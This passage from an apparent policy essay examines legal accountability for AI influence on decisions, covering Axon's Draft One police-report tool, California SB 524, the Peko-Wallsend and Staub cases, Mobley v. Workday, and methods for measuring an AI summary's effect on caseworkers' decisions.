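EFF found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the software had written. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could list them because it puts a disclosure in every such report. It searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four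 months.

An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company did not store drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and lawyers. Axon defended the practice more formally in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that the tool mirrored how police had always worked, with departments saving only the final, approved report.

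This point has some merit, since nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every sentence she deletes. EFF replies that one person writes and deletes those sentences, whereas Draft One involves a company's software as well as an officer. EFF has the better argument for anyone studying upstream influence, because the discarded draft records the text the officer saw before she decided what to say.

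Prosecutors have mostly worried about how officers will look in court. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, acknowledged in a Fortune interview (2024) that prosecutors never want to hear an officer testify that "The AI wrote that, I didn't". The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any narrative that officers produced with AI. Its memo cites an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested a disclosure in each report instead. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has urged caution as more of the state's departments adopt the tools (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

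### California's law and Utah's

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored SB 524, which became California's Penal Code section 13663 in October 2025. The section requires every police agency to have a policy on reports that officers write fully or partly with AI. Such a report must name the program and state prominently, on each page or in the text, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

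The agency must also keep the first draft, which the law defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. Vendors may not sell the information that police give them to process.

The enacted text does not require the audit trail to record changes made after the first draft, although the Federation of American Scientists describes the trail as a record of those changes. The state Assembly had narrowed this part of the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). Anyone who wants to know what the officer changed has to compare the first draft with the signed report.

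Utah was the first state with a law of this kind. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires a policy, a disclaimer in the report and a certification from the report's author, but it does not require anyone to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer in Utah can therefore learn that AI wrote some of a report, but not which part.

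In another respect, Utah's law is broader because it covers any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. California's law covers tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it probably doesn't cover an officer who types her notes into a general chatbot.

### Comparing the draft with the signed report

Suppose Officer Lane works in California and her department has kept both the first draft and the recording. Her report on Mr Doyle might contain four problems.

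| What the recording shows | First draft | Signed report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle says, "Yeah, yeah, but listen" | Doyle "confirmed" the push | Same | The AI made the error and Lane left it in |
| Doyle's hands are open | Nothing about his hands | "He clenched his fists" | Lane added the error |
| The neighbour says he has been drinking | Included | Missing | Lane removed a fact that might help Doyle |
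| The neighbour is blocking the door | Missing | Missing | The AI left it out and Lane did not add it |

Without the draft, the first two problems would look the same, as false statements in a report that Lane signed. EFF worries that officers could blame the AI for their own lies. The draft prevents Lane from blaming the AI for the clenched fists. It also allows her to be judged more fairly for "confirmed", since carelessness is a lesser fault than invention.

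The blocked door is harder to find because it appears in neither text, so only someone who watches the recording will notice it. Section 13663 requires the agency to record which footage the AI used, but does not itself require the agency to keep that footage.

The draft also cannot show what Lane would have written on her own. If she signed it unchanged, she may not have read it, or it may have said just what she wanted to say. Heavy editing does not settle the question either, because she could rewrite every sentence and still keep the draft's order of events. The draft began with the push. Writing from memory, she might have begun with the blocked door and treated the push as a response to it.

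To find out, a department would need a counterfactual test. It could randomly assign some officers to work without the tool, as the Manchester trial did, or have officers write a short account before they see the draft. Adams recommends something close to the second method, though not as a test. He wants officers to start with their own outline or notes, let the AI tidy them, and then edit every sentence, because he thinks writing is how people work out what they know. If departments also kept those notes, they would have a rough record of each officer's view before the AI influenced it.

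A large collection of drafts could also reveal a slant that no single report would. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company that sells other police technology has an interest in how reports describe it, and could train its AI to play down that technology or describe it favorably. This is a warning about incentives, not a finding. Axon's Tasers are an obvious case, which a researcher could check with a few thousand drafts and the matching footage.

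The law leaves two gaps in that evidence. It requires agencies to keep the first draft but not later ones. If Lane generates three drafts and edits the third, comparing her report with the first will make the software's changes look like hers. The law also does not cover the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model. Adams objects that these are hidden even from the police who use the tool, although they help produce a document on which somebody's freedom may depend. The Home Office's unpublished prompt for asylum summaries raises the same problem.

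### An influence-based rule without a threshold

SB 524 is an influence-based rule, since its duties apply even though an officer signs the report and other people decide what to do with it. The duties depend only on whether the officer used the AI tool, so nobody has to measure its influence first. By contrast, an American federal agency must ask whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and a provider in the EU must ask whether its system materially influences one. A Californian police department cannot escape the duties by insisting that its officers check everything, because the law already requires those checks.

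The disclosure that AI helped write a report uses the same words whether the AI wrote 5 per cent of it or 95, and prosecutors may stop noticing it once it appears on most of what they read. The first draft makes up for this by letting people examine the AI's contribution in the few cases where somebody disputes the report. Storing the drafts should cost little. At a generous 10 kilobytes each, Palm Beach County's 3,000 drafts would take up 30 megabytes, about as much as a minute or two of video.

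A rule that depends on use can still miss some influence. Suppose Lane reads the draft, closes it and types her own version. She could argue that AI generated no part of her report, although the draft may have shaped all of it.

The section also does not say whether the defence may see the draft, and it sets no penalty for an agency that loses one. In AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, Ferguson raises the question of access to the audit logs. Mr Doyle's lawyer may have to rely on the general rules about what prosecutors must disclose. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement, so he probably could not use a difference between the draft and the final report to argue that Lane had contradicted herself. That is reasonable, since she did not write the draft. He could still ask her why she removed the mention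 of the neighbour's drinking.

### Compliance and cost in 2026

In July 2025, EFF wrote that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it did not retain drafts. California's police departments therefore needed a version that retained them to use it lawfully from January 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no statewide audit of whether departments were keeping drafts, and no reported court ruling that depended on a retained draft.

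The state may have to reimburse local agencies for the cost of complying, under a clause reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The software itself probably costs much more. Adams says that Draft One alone would have cost the department in his trial roughly a quarter of a million dollars, or about 11 per cent of what it had left after paying its staff. The department decided not to buy it.

The disclosure requirement probably changed little, since Adams says commercial vendors were already providing something similar. The retention requirement is new, and it gives departments data they can use without waiting for a court case. A police chief could start by counting how many drafts officers sign unchanged, then have someone compare a sample of those with the recordings.

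## How courts treat a decision built on someone else's faulty report

Ministers decide from briefs that officials prepare, and personnel managers dismiss people they barely know because of what a supervisor wrote. Courts have therefore already developed rules for decisions based on another person's faulty report. Some of these rules would apply to an AI summary almost unchanged, while others depend on a motive that software doesn't have.

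### A brief that left out a correction

In the Peko-Wallsend case of 1986, the High Court of Australia considered a decision by a minister who had relied on an incomplete brief. Under the law on Aboriginal land rights in the Northern Territory, a commissioner investigates a land claim and comments on the harm a grant might do to other people. The Minister for Aboriginal Affairs then decides whether to recommend the grant.

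Mining companies had an interest in a uranium deposit on land under claim. They did not tell the commissioner exactly where the deposit was, so his report understated how much they could lose. They later wrote to the government to correct the report. By the time of the decision there was a new minister. His department left the correction out of its brief, so he did not know about it when he decided in favour of the grant.

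The court held that the decision was invalid. A decider has to consider what the law requires, but not everything that might be relevant. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd [1986] HCA 40* (1986) explains that judges work out what the law requires by interpreting the statute that gives the decider the power. This statute required the minister to consider the harm to others. The judges inferred that he had to use the most recent information available, because otherwise he could approve a grant based on a report that his department had reason to doubt. He had not seen the companies' letters, but his department had them. A case note, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (2025), lists his "constructive knowledge" among the issues, meaning that the law could treat him as knowing what his department knew.

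Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read every paper and may rely on his officials' summary of the facts. But if the minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he has to consider, he has not considered that fact, and his decision is unlawful. Nobody has to prove that the officials meant to mislead him or were careless.

Justice Mason wrote that a court should not overturn a decision if the missing factor was too insignificant to have made a material difference. The court also let the minister decide how much weight the correction deserved. He could have read the letters, noted that the companies had caused the confusion themselves, and approved the grant anyway.

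The exception for trivial omissions makes the rule usable for summaries, since every summary leaves things out. If Mr Hale's file contained a letter from his sister repeating that walking hurts him, a summary could safely omit it, but not the physiotherapist's note on page 112, which bears directly on the legal test. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act have no comparable rule for what a "neutral" summary may omit.

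### Knowledge that the decider does not have

English judges considered a similar problem in 2005, in *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health*. Trade bodies challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy that regulators had linked to liver damage. One of their complaints was that officials had not properly informed the minister about an expert's views. The government argued that because officials act in the minister's name, the minister should be treated as knowing what they knew.

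The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. According to Casemine, it confirmed that civil servants act in the name of ministers but did not treat their knowledge as the minister's. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would embarrass both the government and the courts if a minister could lawfully decide a matter he knew nothing about just because somebody in his department knew all about it.

The trade bodies still lost. Sedley drew on the Australian case and held that the minister needed to know only facts so important that nobody could properly consider the matter without them. The missing information about the expert did not meet that test.

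The Australian judges counted officials' knowledge against a minister who had ignored what his department knew, while the English judges would not let the government use officials' knowledge to defend a decision. Neither approach lets a department excuse a minister's ignorance by pointing to a well-informed official. The mining companies won and the trade bodies lost mainly because the missing information differed in importance.

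### The summary as a brief

Mr Hale's lawyer could use this reasoning almost unchanged. The caseworker relied on a summary that omitted a material fact, so she did not consider that fact. The lawyer would not have to show that the AI made the decision, that its influence crossed some threshold or that anyone programmed it badly. The lawyers who criticised the Home Office's asylum tools made a related argument about evidence that caseworkers overlook.

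The agency could reply that the caseworker had access to the whole file, and courts often presume that officials have considered the papers in front of them. But if a colleague's knowledge does not count as the minister's, the contents of a page the caseworker never opened probably should not count as hers. The presumption also makes less sense in an office that provides summaries so that people don't have to read everything. A court might be stricter with the caseworker than with a minister, because reading files is a much larger part of her job.

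The agency could also argue that it considered page 112 because its software searched all 140 pages. That is hard to square with Sedley's reasoning that even an official's knowledge does not automatically become the minister's. In a related case, *Pintarich* (2018), a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that view, a software search of page 112 would hardly count as considering it. The dissenting judge thought the law would have to adapt as officials handed more decisions to machines.

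A court that finds an omission of this kind normally sends the case back for a new decision rather than ordering the agency to repair its search tool. A second caseworker might read the same summary unless the judgment or the agency's lawyers require her to open the file. In the invented office with 45 undetected errors, Mr Hale's victory would leave the errors in 44 other people's cases uncorrected. But the agency would then know about the fault, which would make the next case harder to defend.

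### The cat's paw

American employment lawyers use the term "cat's paw" liability for cases where a biased person uses an unbiased decision-maker to harm someone. Employer Law Report (2011) traces the name to a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paw, and the monkey gets the chestnuts.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, missed work to train with the Army Reserve, and two of his supervisors resented it. One gave him a written warning for leaving his work area and ordered him to report whenever he had no patients. The other later told Linda Buck, the head of personnel, that Staub had broken this order. Staub said he had left a message. Buck looked at his personnel file and fired him.

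Staub conceded that Buck herself had nothing against the military. A jury still found that hostility to his service had been a motivating factor, and awarded him $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Under its test, an employer is liable if:

- a supervisor performs an act motivated by hostility to the employee's military service
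- the supervisor intends the act to lead to dismissal or another adverse employment action
- the act is a proximate cause of that result.

*Proximate cause* means a reasonably direct connection between the act and the harm, which excludes remote or merely accidental causes. An act can be a proximate cause even if somebody else exercises judgment afterwards, and a harm can have more than one proximate cause. Buck's judgment was therefore a cause of the dismissal, but it did not prevent the supervisors' actions from being a cause too.

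The hospital argued that Buck's own investigation should have removed the effect of the supervisors' bias. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, the court held that an investigation would not by itself remove liability. The biased report can remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. The personnel file Buck consulted, for example, contained the first supervisor's warning. Mr Hale's caseworker would face a similar problem if she checked the summary by clicking its link, because the same search selected the linked page.

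Justice Scalia also pointed out that, under the hospital's argument, an employer could avoid liability for almost anything its supervisors did by separating its personnel officer from them, giving her the final say, and asking her to look at the file. An agency can avoid a decision-based rule in much the same way, by having a person sign the decision. Justices Alito and Thomas agreed with the result but would have given more protection to employers that carried out a reasonable investigation, though a reasonable investigation can still start from bad information.

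### Hostility without a hostile person

Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise personnel records, and the summary for Mr Reyes, an army reservist, describes him as "frequently unavailable". It omits that every absence was for military training. A fair-minded manager dismisses him because of the summary.

If a hostile supervisor wrote "frequently unavailable" in the file to get Reyes dismissed, and the software only repeated it, Staub should readily apply. The supervisor had the motive and the intent, and the software's accurate repetition of his note was foreseeable, so it should not break the chain of causation between the note and the dismissal. Staub could also apply if he prompted the model to stress absences and leave out the reasons for them.

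If no such person exists, the case under Staub probably fails. The model may have learned from old records to describe reservists badly, but it did not resent Reyes's service or want him to lose his job. Treating a statistical tendency as hostility would stretch the test far. Even if the employer knew about the tendency, that may not be enough. In a different kind of discrimination case, described below, a federal judge repeated the rule that an employer's awareness of a policy's harmful effects does not by itself establish intent.

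This leaves a gap because Reyes could lose his job over the same sentence in either case. The American doctrine of *disparate impact* partly fills it. Under this doctrine, an employment practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. A claimant has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, and the employer can then try to justify the practice. However, the claimant needs statistics about many people, and the doctrine does not cover every kind of discrimination.

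### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

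In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that the anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors like itself. In July 2024, Judge Rita F. Lin allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims about race, age and disability to proceed. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and other courts had held outside companies liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. Rejecting applicants and choosing who advances are such functions, and if Mobley's allegations were true, Workday's customers had delegated them to its tools.

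Lin also held that Workday's role was "no less significant" because it allegedly acted through AI instead of a person reviewing résumés in an office. Otherwise, a company that calculated discriminatory pensions by hand would be liable, but could avoid liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculations.

A software vendor isn't an employer's agent if its product only carries out the employer's instructions. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company isn't liable, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did more, by "participating in the decision-making process".

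The analogy is limited because the agent is Workday, a company that people run, and not the AI. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. At the hearing, she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Without agency liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, since the employers would not know and the vendor would not count as an employer. This is very close to a cat's paw case, with the vendor as the monkey and the employer as the cat.

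The 2024 ruling came before any trial, so Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She did not find that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Who was denied a recommendation

In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

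Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone and that its software cannot reject people without the employer's involvement. Lin answered that participating in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Even if a recruiter makes the final choice, a "low" label could count as denying a recommendation.

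The table applies the definition to some invented applicants over 40.

| What happened to the application | Part of the collective? |
|---|---|
| AI labelled it "low", and the recruiter saw the label | Probably yes |
| AI labelled it "fair", and the recruiter saw the label | Unclear, because the order left open which labels count |
| AI labelled it "low", but the label never reached the employer and nothing was automatically rejected | No |
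| The employer's own filter removed everyone without a driving licence | No |
| AI wrote a summary with no label or ranking, and the recruiter rejected the applicant | Probably not |

Lin did not require proof that each applicant would otherwise have got the job. When applicants seek an order to stop a discriminatory practice, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. The applicants could therefore pursue the claim together "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight on those recommendations". An applicant who wants damages may have to show more, including that they were qualified.

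This comes close to accountability for influence. A recruiter may have ignored a biased label in one case and followed it in another, but both applicants faced the same disadvantage. Under this approach, Mr Hale could object to a search that tends to miss handwritten notes without proving that it determined the outcome of his own case. But the American rule covers discrimination only on particular grounds, and having a physiotherapist who writes by hand is not one of them. He would need to show that the search disadvantages a protected group, perhaps disabled people with a certain kind of treatment.

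### The case in late 2026

Federal agencies now offer less help with such claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Mobley's lawsuit could continue because private claimants can enforce these statutes without the government.

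In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken that view, but Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim. An appeal could still end the claim, regardless of the evidence about the software. In June, the court allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

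More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. In its response of 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the existing age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

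Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. This matters because someone who was never scored has no claim under Lin's definition. But applicants can hardly know whether an employer had switched on an AI feature. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, find an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. The lack of evidence may therefore partly reflect applicants' lack of access to the records.

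Its figures may even help the plaintiffs a little. The applicants' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, so about 18 per cent had done so. If that share were typical and employers were independent of each other, someone who applied to 20 of them would have about a 98 per cent chance of reaching at least one with a feature enabled. For someone who applied to only one employer, the chance would be 18 per cent. (Enabling a feature does not prove that it scored every applicant.)

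Workday draws a different conclusion from the same declarations, noting that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups of employers. This comparison resembles a counterfactual test, but a weak one. Suppose that 3 per cent of applications lead to an interview without the AI and 2 per cent with it, a loss of a third of all interviews. Someone who sent 20 applications to each group would have a 54 per cent chance of getting no interviews without the AI and a 67 per cent chance with it. With either group, an applicant would more likely than not get no interviews, so the two experiences could look alike even if the tool did considerable harm.

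The plaintiffs' statistical evidence is also a problem for them. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age when sending notices, but identifying people who may join a case is easier than proving that software treated them worse. She will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

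### From labels to summaries

Mobley's case concerns tools that mostly score or rank, and it is unclear how far Lin's reasoning applies to a tool that only summarises. A summariser is more like Workday's tools than like a spreadsheet, because it selects what to include by standards that the employer did not fully set, but it neither rejects nor recommends anyone. A vendor could replace the label "low" with two sentences about missing experience and argue that it no longer performs any part of the employer's traditional function. If recruiters read only those two sentences, that would be a poor reason to treat the product differently.

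One of the disputed features, Fetch, finds past applicants and shows them to recruiters. The people it leaves out may never learn that a job existed, so they would struggle to join a lawsuit about it. Yet a search that seldom finds older workers could affect them more than a poor label on an application that a recruiter does read.

No court seems to have applied Peko-Wallsend or Staub to an AI summary yet. Lin's order addresses the general comparison between software and people most directly. She accepted the comparison for the function that an employer delegates, but still required a human motive for intentional discrimination. The Australian rule in Peko-Wallsend should be the easiest to extend, because judges would only have to decide what the caseworker considered and whether the missing fact mattered.

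### Getting hold of the summary

The mining companies in Peko-Wallsend knew they had sent a correction, and they could compare it with the brief. Mr Hale knows about his physiotherapist's note, but he may not know that a summary existed. To prove his case, he needs the summary, the original file and some evidence that the caseworker relied on the summary instead of the file.

An agency's description of an AI summary would not be a good substitute for the summary itself. In the kava-kava case, the government gave the court an official's account of what the minister's briefing contained instead of the briefing itself. Sedley criticised this because a witness can honestly describe a document and still understand it differently from a judge. An agency that told a court its AI summary "covered the medical evidence" would create the same problem. California avoids this problem for AI-written police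 reports by requiring the first draft to be kept.

If the agency has deleted the summary, the caseworker may remember only that the file seemed clear. Staub could question his supervisors and Buck in court about what they had written and why, but nobody can usefully cross-examine a language model about its reasons, because its later explanation may not describe what produced the original text.

Lawyers can test a model in a way they can't test a supervisor, by rerunning it on Reyes's file with every mention of military service changed to, say, jury service, and checking whether "frequently unavailable" disappears. Rickman used the same method when he changed the gender in care notes. A single rerun would prove little, because models can produce different summaries from identical files, but a few hundred could reveal a pattern. The test is possible only if the hospital kept the file, the prompt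 and access to the version of the model it used.

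## Whether AI influence can be measured and assigned to someone

To hold anyone accountable for AI influence on decisions, a court or regulator needs a way to detect that influence and a way to decide who should answer for it. Detection is difficult even when lawyers can rerun the model on an altered personnel file. The test may show how the model describes army reservists, but it won't show whether the manager would have kept Mr Reyes after reading a fairer summary.

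An AI system's influence on a decision is the difference between the decision a person makes with its output and the one that person would have made without it. Nobody can observe both decisions in a single case. Mr Hale's caseworker can't forget the summary, and if she decided the case again next month, she might reach a different result for reasons unrelated to AI.

An office can measure the average effect of AI summaries across many cases without seeing the same claim decided both with and without one. It can pick half its files at random, give caseworkers AI summaries of those, and give them only the original documents for the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves should be similar in every other way. If caseworkers grant 50 per cent of claims from the original documents and 47 per cent from summaries, and the groups are large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, the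 tool has lowered the grant rate by three percentage points. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year with summaries, that means 3,000 fewer grants, although the comparison can't identify the people who lost them.

The office also has to choose what "without AI" means. If clerks used to prepare a brief for each caseworker, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is the clerk's brief. Comparing the AI summary with the full file would instead measure how much people lose when nobody reads all 140 pages.

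Asking caseworkers whether the tool influenced them may give unreliable answers, though it would be much cheaper. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their judgments more.

Counting how often people agree with an AI is also a poor way to measure its influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. They would have made many of those decisions anyway. If judges who never saw the recommendations would have matched them 65 per cent of the time, the tool accounts for only five of the 70 percentage points.

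### Two flags that each justify a refusal

In another invented case, Mrs Lund applies for a housing grant. One AI tool flags a mismatch between her stated income and her bank statements. Another tool, from a different company, flags her address as unoccupied. Both flags are wrong. The caseworker refuses the grant, and would have refused it with either flag alone.

To test whether the income flag influenced the decision, an investigator asks what the caseworker would have done without it. She would still have refused because of the address flag. Likewise, if only the address flag had been removed, she would have refused because of the income flag. By this simple counterfactual test, neither flag had any influence, and each company can truthfully say that its product made no difference. Yet Mrs Lund would have received her grant if both flags had been absent.

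Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together. One solution is to ask whether a flag was a necessary part of some set of facts that was enough for a refusal. Both flags pass that test, since each was enough by itself. Another is to add the flags one at a time, in every possible order, and average their effects. Whichever flag comes first turns a grant into a refusal and the second adds nothing, so each gets half of the influence. This works well for two flags, but ten AI outputs can appear in 1,024 combinations, and it would be impractical to have a caseworker decide a claim that many times.

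It is more practical to remove all the AI systems' outputs at once and see whether the result changes. This test is also necessary in Mr Hale's case, because his caseworker would still have refused him based on the summary if she hadn't seen the recommendation, and might well have followed the recommendation if she hadn't seen the summary. Testing each output separately could therefore suggest that both were harmless, although both rested on the same eight pages.

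### Methods and what they cost

The cheapest tests examine an AI's output without involving any decisions. An auditor can swap one attribute in a set of test files, as Rickman did with gender in care notes, and compare the AI's summaries. The main expense is computing time, but the test reveals only the biases that someone thought to look for.

The same method can test whether a particular page has any effect on the output. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, gave language models company filings and asked for investment judgments. For each of 12 American companies, they inserted a passage about a financial risk, such as a settlement payment. They then compared the model's judgment with its average judgment across five neutral passages of equal length inserted in the same place. They call the difference "marginal decision influence".

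In a short filing of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), the risk passage raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect shrank as unrelated text made the filing longer, and somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens it became indistinguishable from the effect of neutral text. Even at 128,000 tokens, the model could find the passage for all 12 companies when asked about it directly. When the system first summarised the filing in chunks, the passage had no influence at any length, because the summaries left it out.

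If an auditor asks Mr Hale's system whether the file contains a physiotherapist's note, a correct "yes" is no evidence that the note affects the summary. A better test would be to plant a decisive note at a random place in 100 test files and count the summaries that mention it. If all 100 do, the true omission rate is probably below 3 per cent, at least for notes like the planted ones. The auditor would learn little about handwritten notes from a test that used typed ones. Liu and Liu studied judgments by AI, not by people, so a test of this kind also doesn't cover the caseworker's judgment.

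Comparing real summaries with their sources can uncover faults that nobody thought to plant. Reviewing a transcript unaided took 72 minutes in the Home Office pilot, so 100 comparisons at that rate would take 120 hours. The comparisons give a rate of omission, which overstates the tool's influence if caseworkers catch some of the omissions. An office that knows how many they catch can correct for this. In the invented benefits office, 6 per cent of summaries omitted a decisive fact and staff missed three-quarters of those omissions, so the tool changed about 4.5 per cent of decisions. This estimate excludes any influence from slanted wording.

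Random assignment captures both, because it compares the decisions themselves. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) set out a method for trials that randomly assign whether the human decider receives the AI's recommendation. They use it to estimate how often people alone, people with AI, and AI alone make correct decisions, and they applied it to their own trial of a risk assessment tool for defendants awaiting trial. These estimates matter because a tool that lowers the grant rate by three points may be causing mistakes or preventing them.

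The main cost of random assignment is the number of cases. Suppose an agency normally grants 50 per cent of claims and wants to detect a change of three percentage points. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and ask for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360

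The 7.85 is the square of the sum of 1.96 (for the 5 per cent risk) and 0.84 (for the 80 per cent power). The terms in brackets are the natural variation in each group when about half of all claims succeed, and 0.03 is the change the agency wants to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that change, smaller changes require many more cases. A 10-point change would need about 390 cases in each group, and a 1-point change about 39,000.

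If summaries saved 23 minutes a case, as in the Home Office pilot, an agency that withheld them from 4,360 cases would lose about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. It would lose much less time if it ran the test while introducing the tool, because few agencies can give a new tool to everyone on the same day anyway. The agency could choose at random which files get summaries first.

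In a *blind second decision*, another caseworker decides the same claim from the full file without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The office can then review any claims with different results before it sends the letters. But two competent people often disagree even when neither uses AI, so the office also needs a set of claims that two people each decide from the full file. If those pairs disagree on 10 per cent of claims, and pairs in which one person used an AI summary disagree on 15 per cent, the summaries probably explain the extra five points.

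Second decisions can also reveal changes that cancel out. Suppose that, compared with the full file, 9 per cent of claimants lose a grant when the caseworker uses a summary and 6 per cent gain one. A comparison of grant rates would show only the three-point net loss. About 1,300 files with two decisions each would be enough to detect that loss, with the same power as before. Each file needs another full reading of 72 minutes, which adds up to about 1,560 hours, close to the time needed for random assignment.

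For Mr Hale alone, a second decision would be weak evidence at best. If a fresh caseworker read all 140 pages and granted the claim, the agency could say that the two caseworkers disagreed. Ten fresh readers would provide stronger evidence, but no agency will pay for ten readers whenever someone complains. It is easier to establish whether the decider saw a fact that she had to consider, which is roughly what the Australian judges asked in Peko-Wallsend. The agency can then have her redo the decision with page 112 in front of her, even if no one can prove what she would have decided had she seen it the first time.

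### When nobody works without AI

Such comparisons become harder as AI moves into earlier stages of the work. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States. Most believed they had the final say, but generative AI had helped define the jobs, write the interview rubrics and summarise the interviews. *Resume-ing Control* calls it an "invisible architect". One director described a team that used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item did not belong.

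If that team's employer withheld AI summaries from half the candidates, the comparison wouldn't detect the influence of item seven, because the rubric would affect the scores of both halves. The employer could instead use human-written rubrics for a random selection of vacancies. But candidates for the same vacancy share a rubric and an interviewer, so the test would need many vacancies, not just many candidates. Surati and colleagues point out that current bias tests don't work well for text such as a rubric, which has no clear connection to any particular rejection.

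A junior recruiter said she was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she ever lost access to it. If many people in an office are in her position, a comparison group working without AI will be out of practice, so it won't show how people decided before the tool arrived, and the tool will look better by comparison. Similarly, a second reader who has used a summariser for two years may have learned to look only for the kinds of things it includes. Both problems are reasons to measure influence early.

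### Who could have prevented the fault

Measuring a change of three points, even accurately, does not establish who should be held responsible for it. Dividing the change into percentages would bring back the problem of the two flags. It is usually easier to work out who could have prevented a particular fault.

| Fault in Mr Hale's case | Who could have prevented it | A suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
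| The search tends to miss handwritten notes | The developer | Measure how often this happens and tell customers |
| The summary has no field for recovery time | The agency, which knows the legal test | Have someone who knows the law approve the template |
| Staff have too little time to open files | The agency | Allow time for checks, and compare a sample of summaries with the files |
| The reasons never deal with the word "repeatedly" | The caseworker | Address every part of the legal test, and open the file if the summary is silent on one |

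The caseworker's duty is the smallest, but it isn't trivial. Although she could not have known about page 112, she could have noticed that nothing in front of her dealt with repeated walking.

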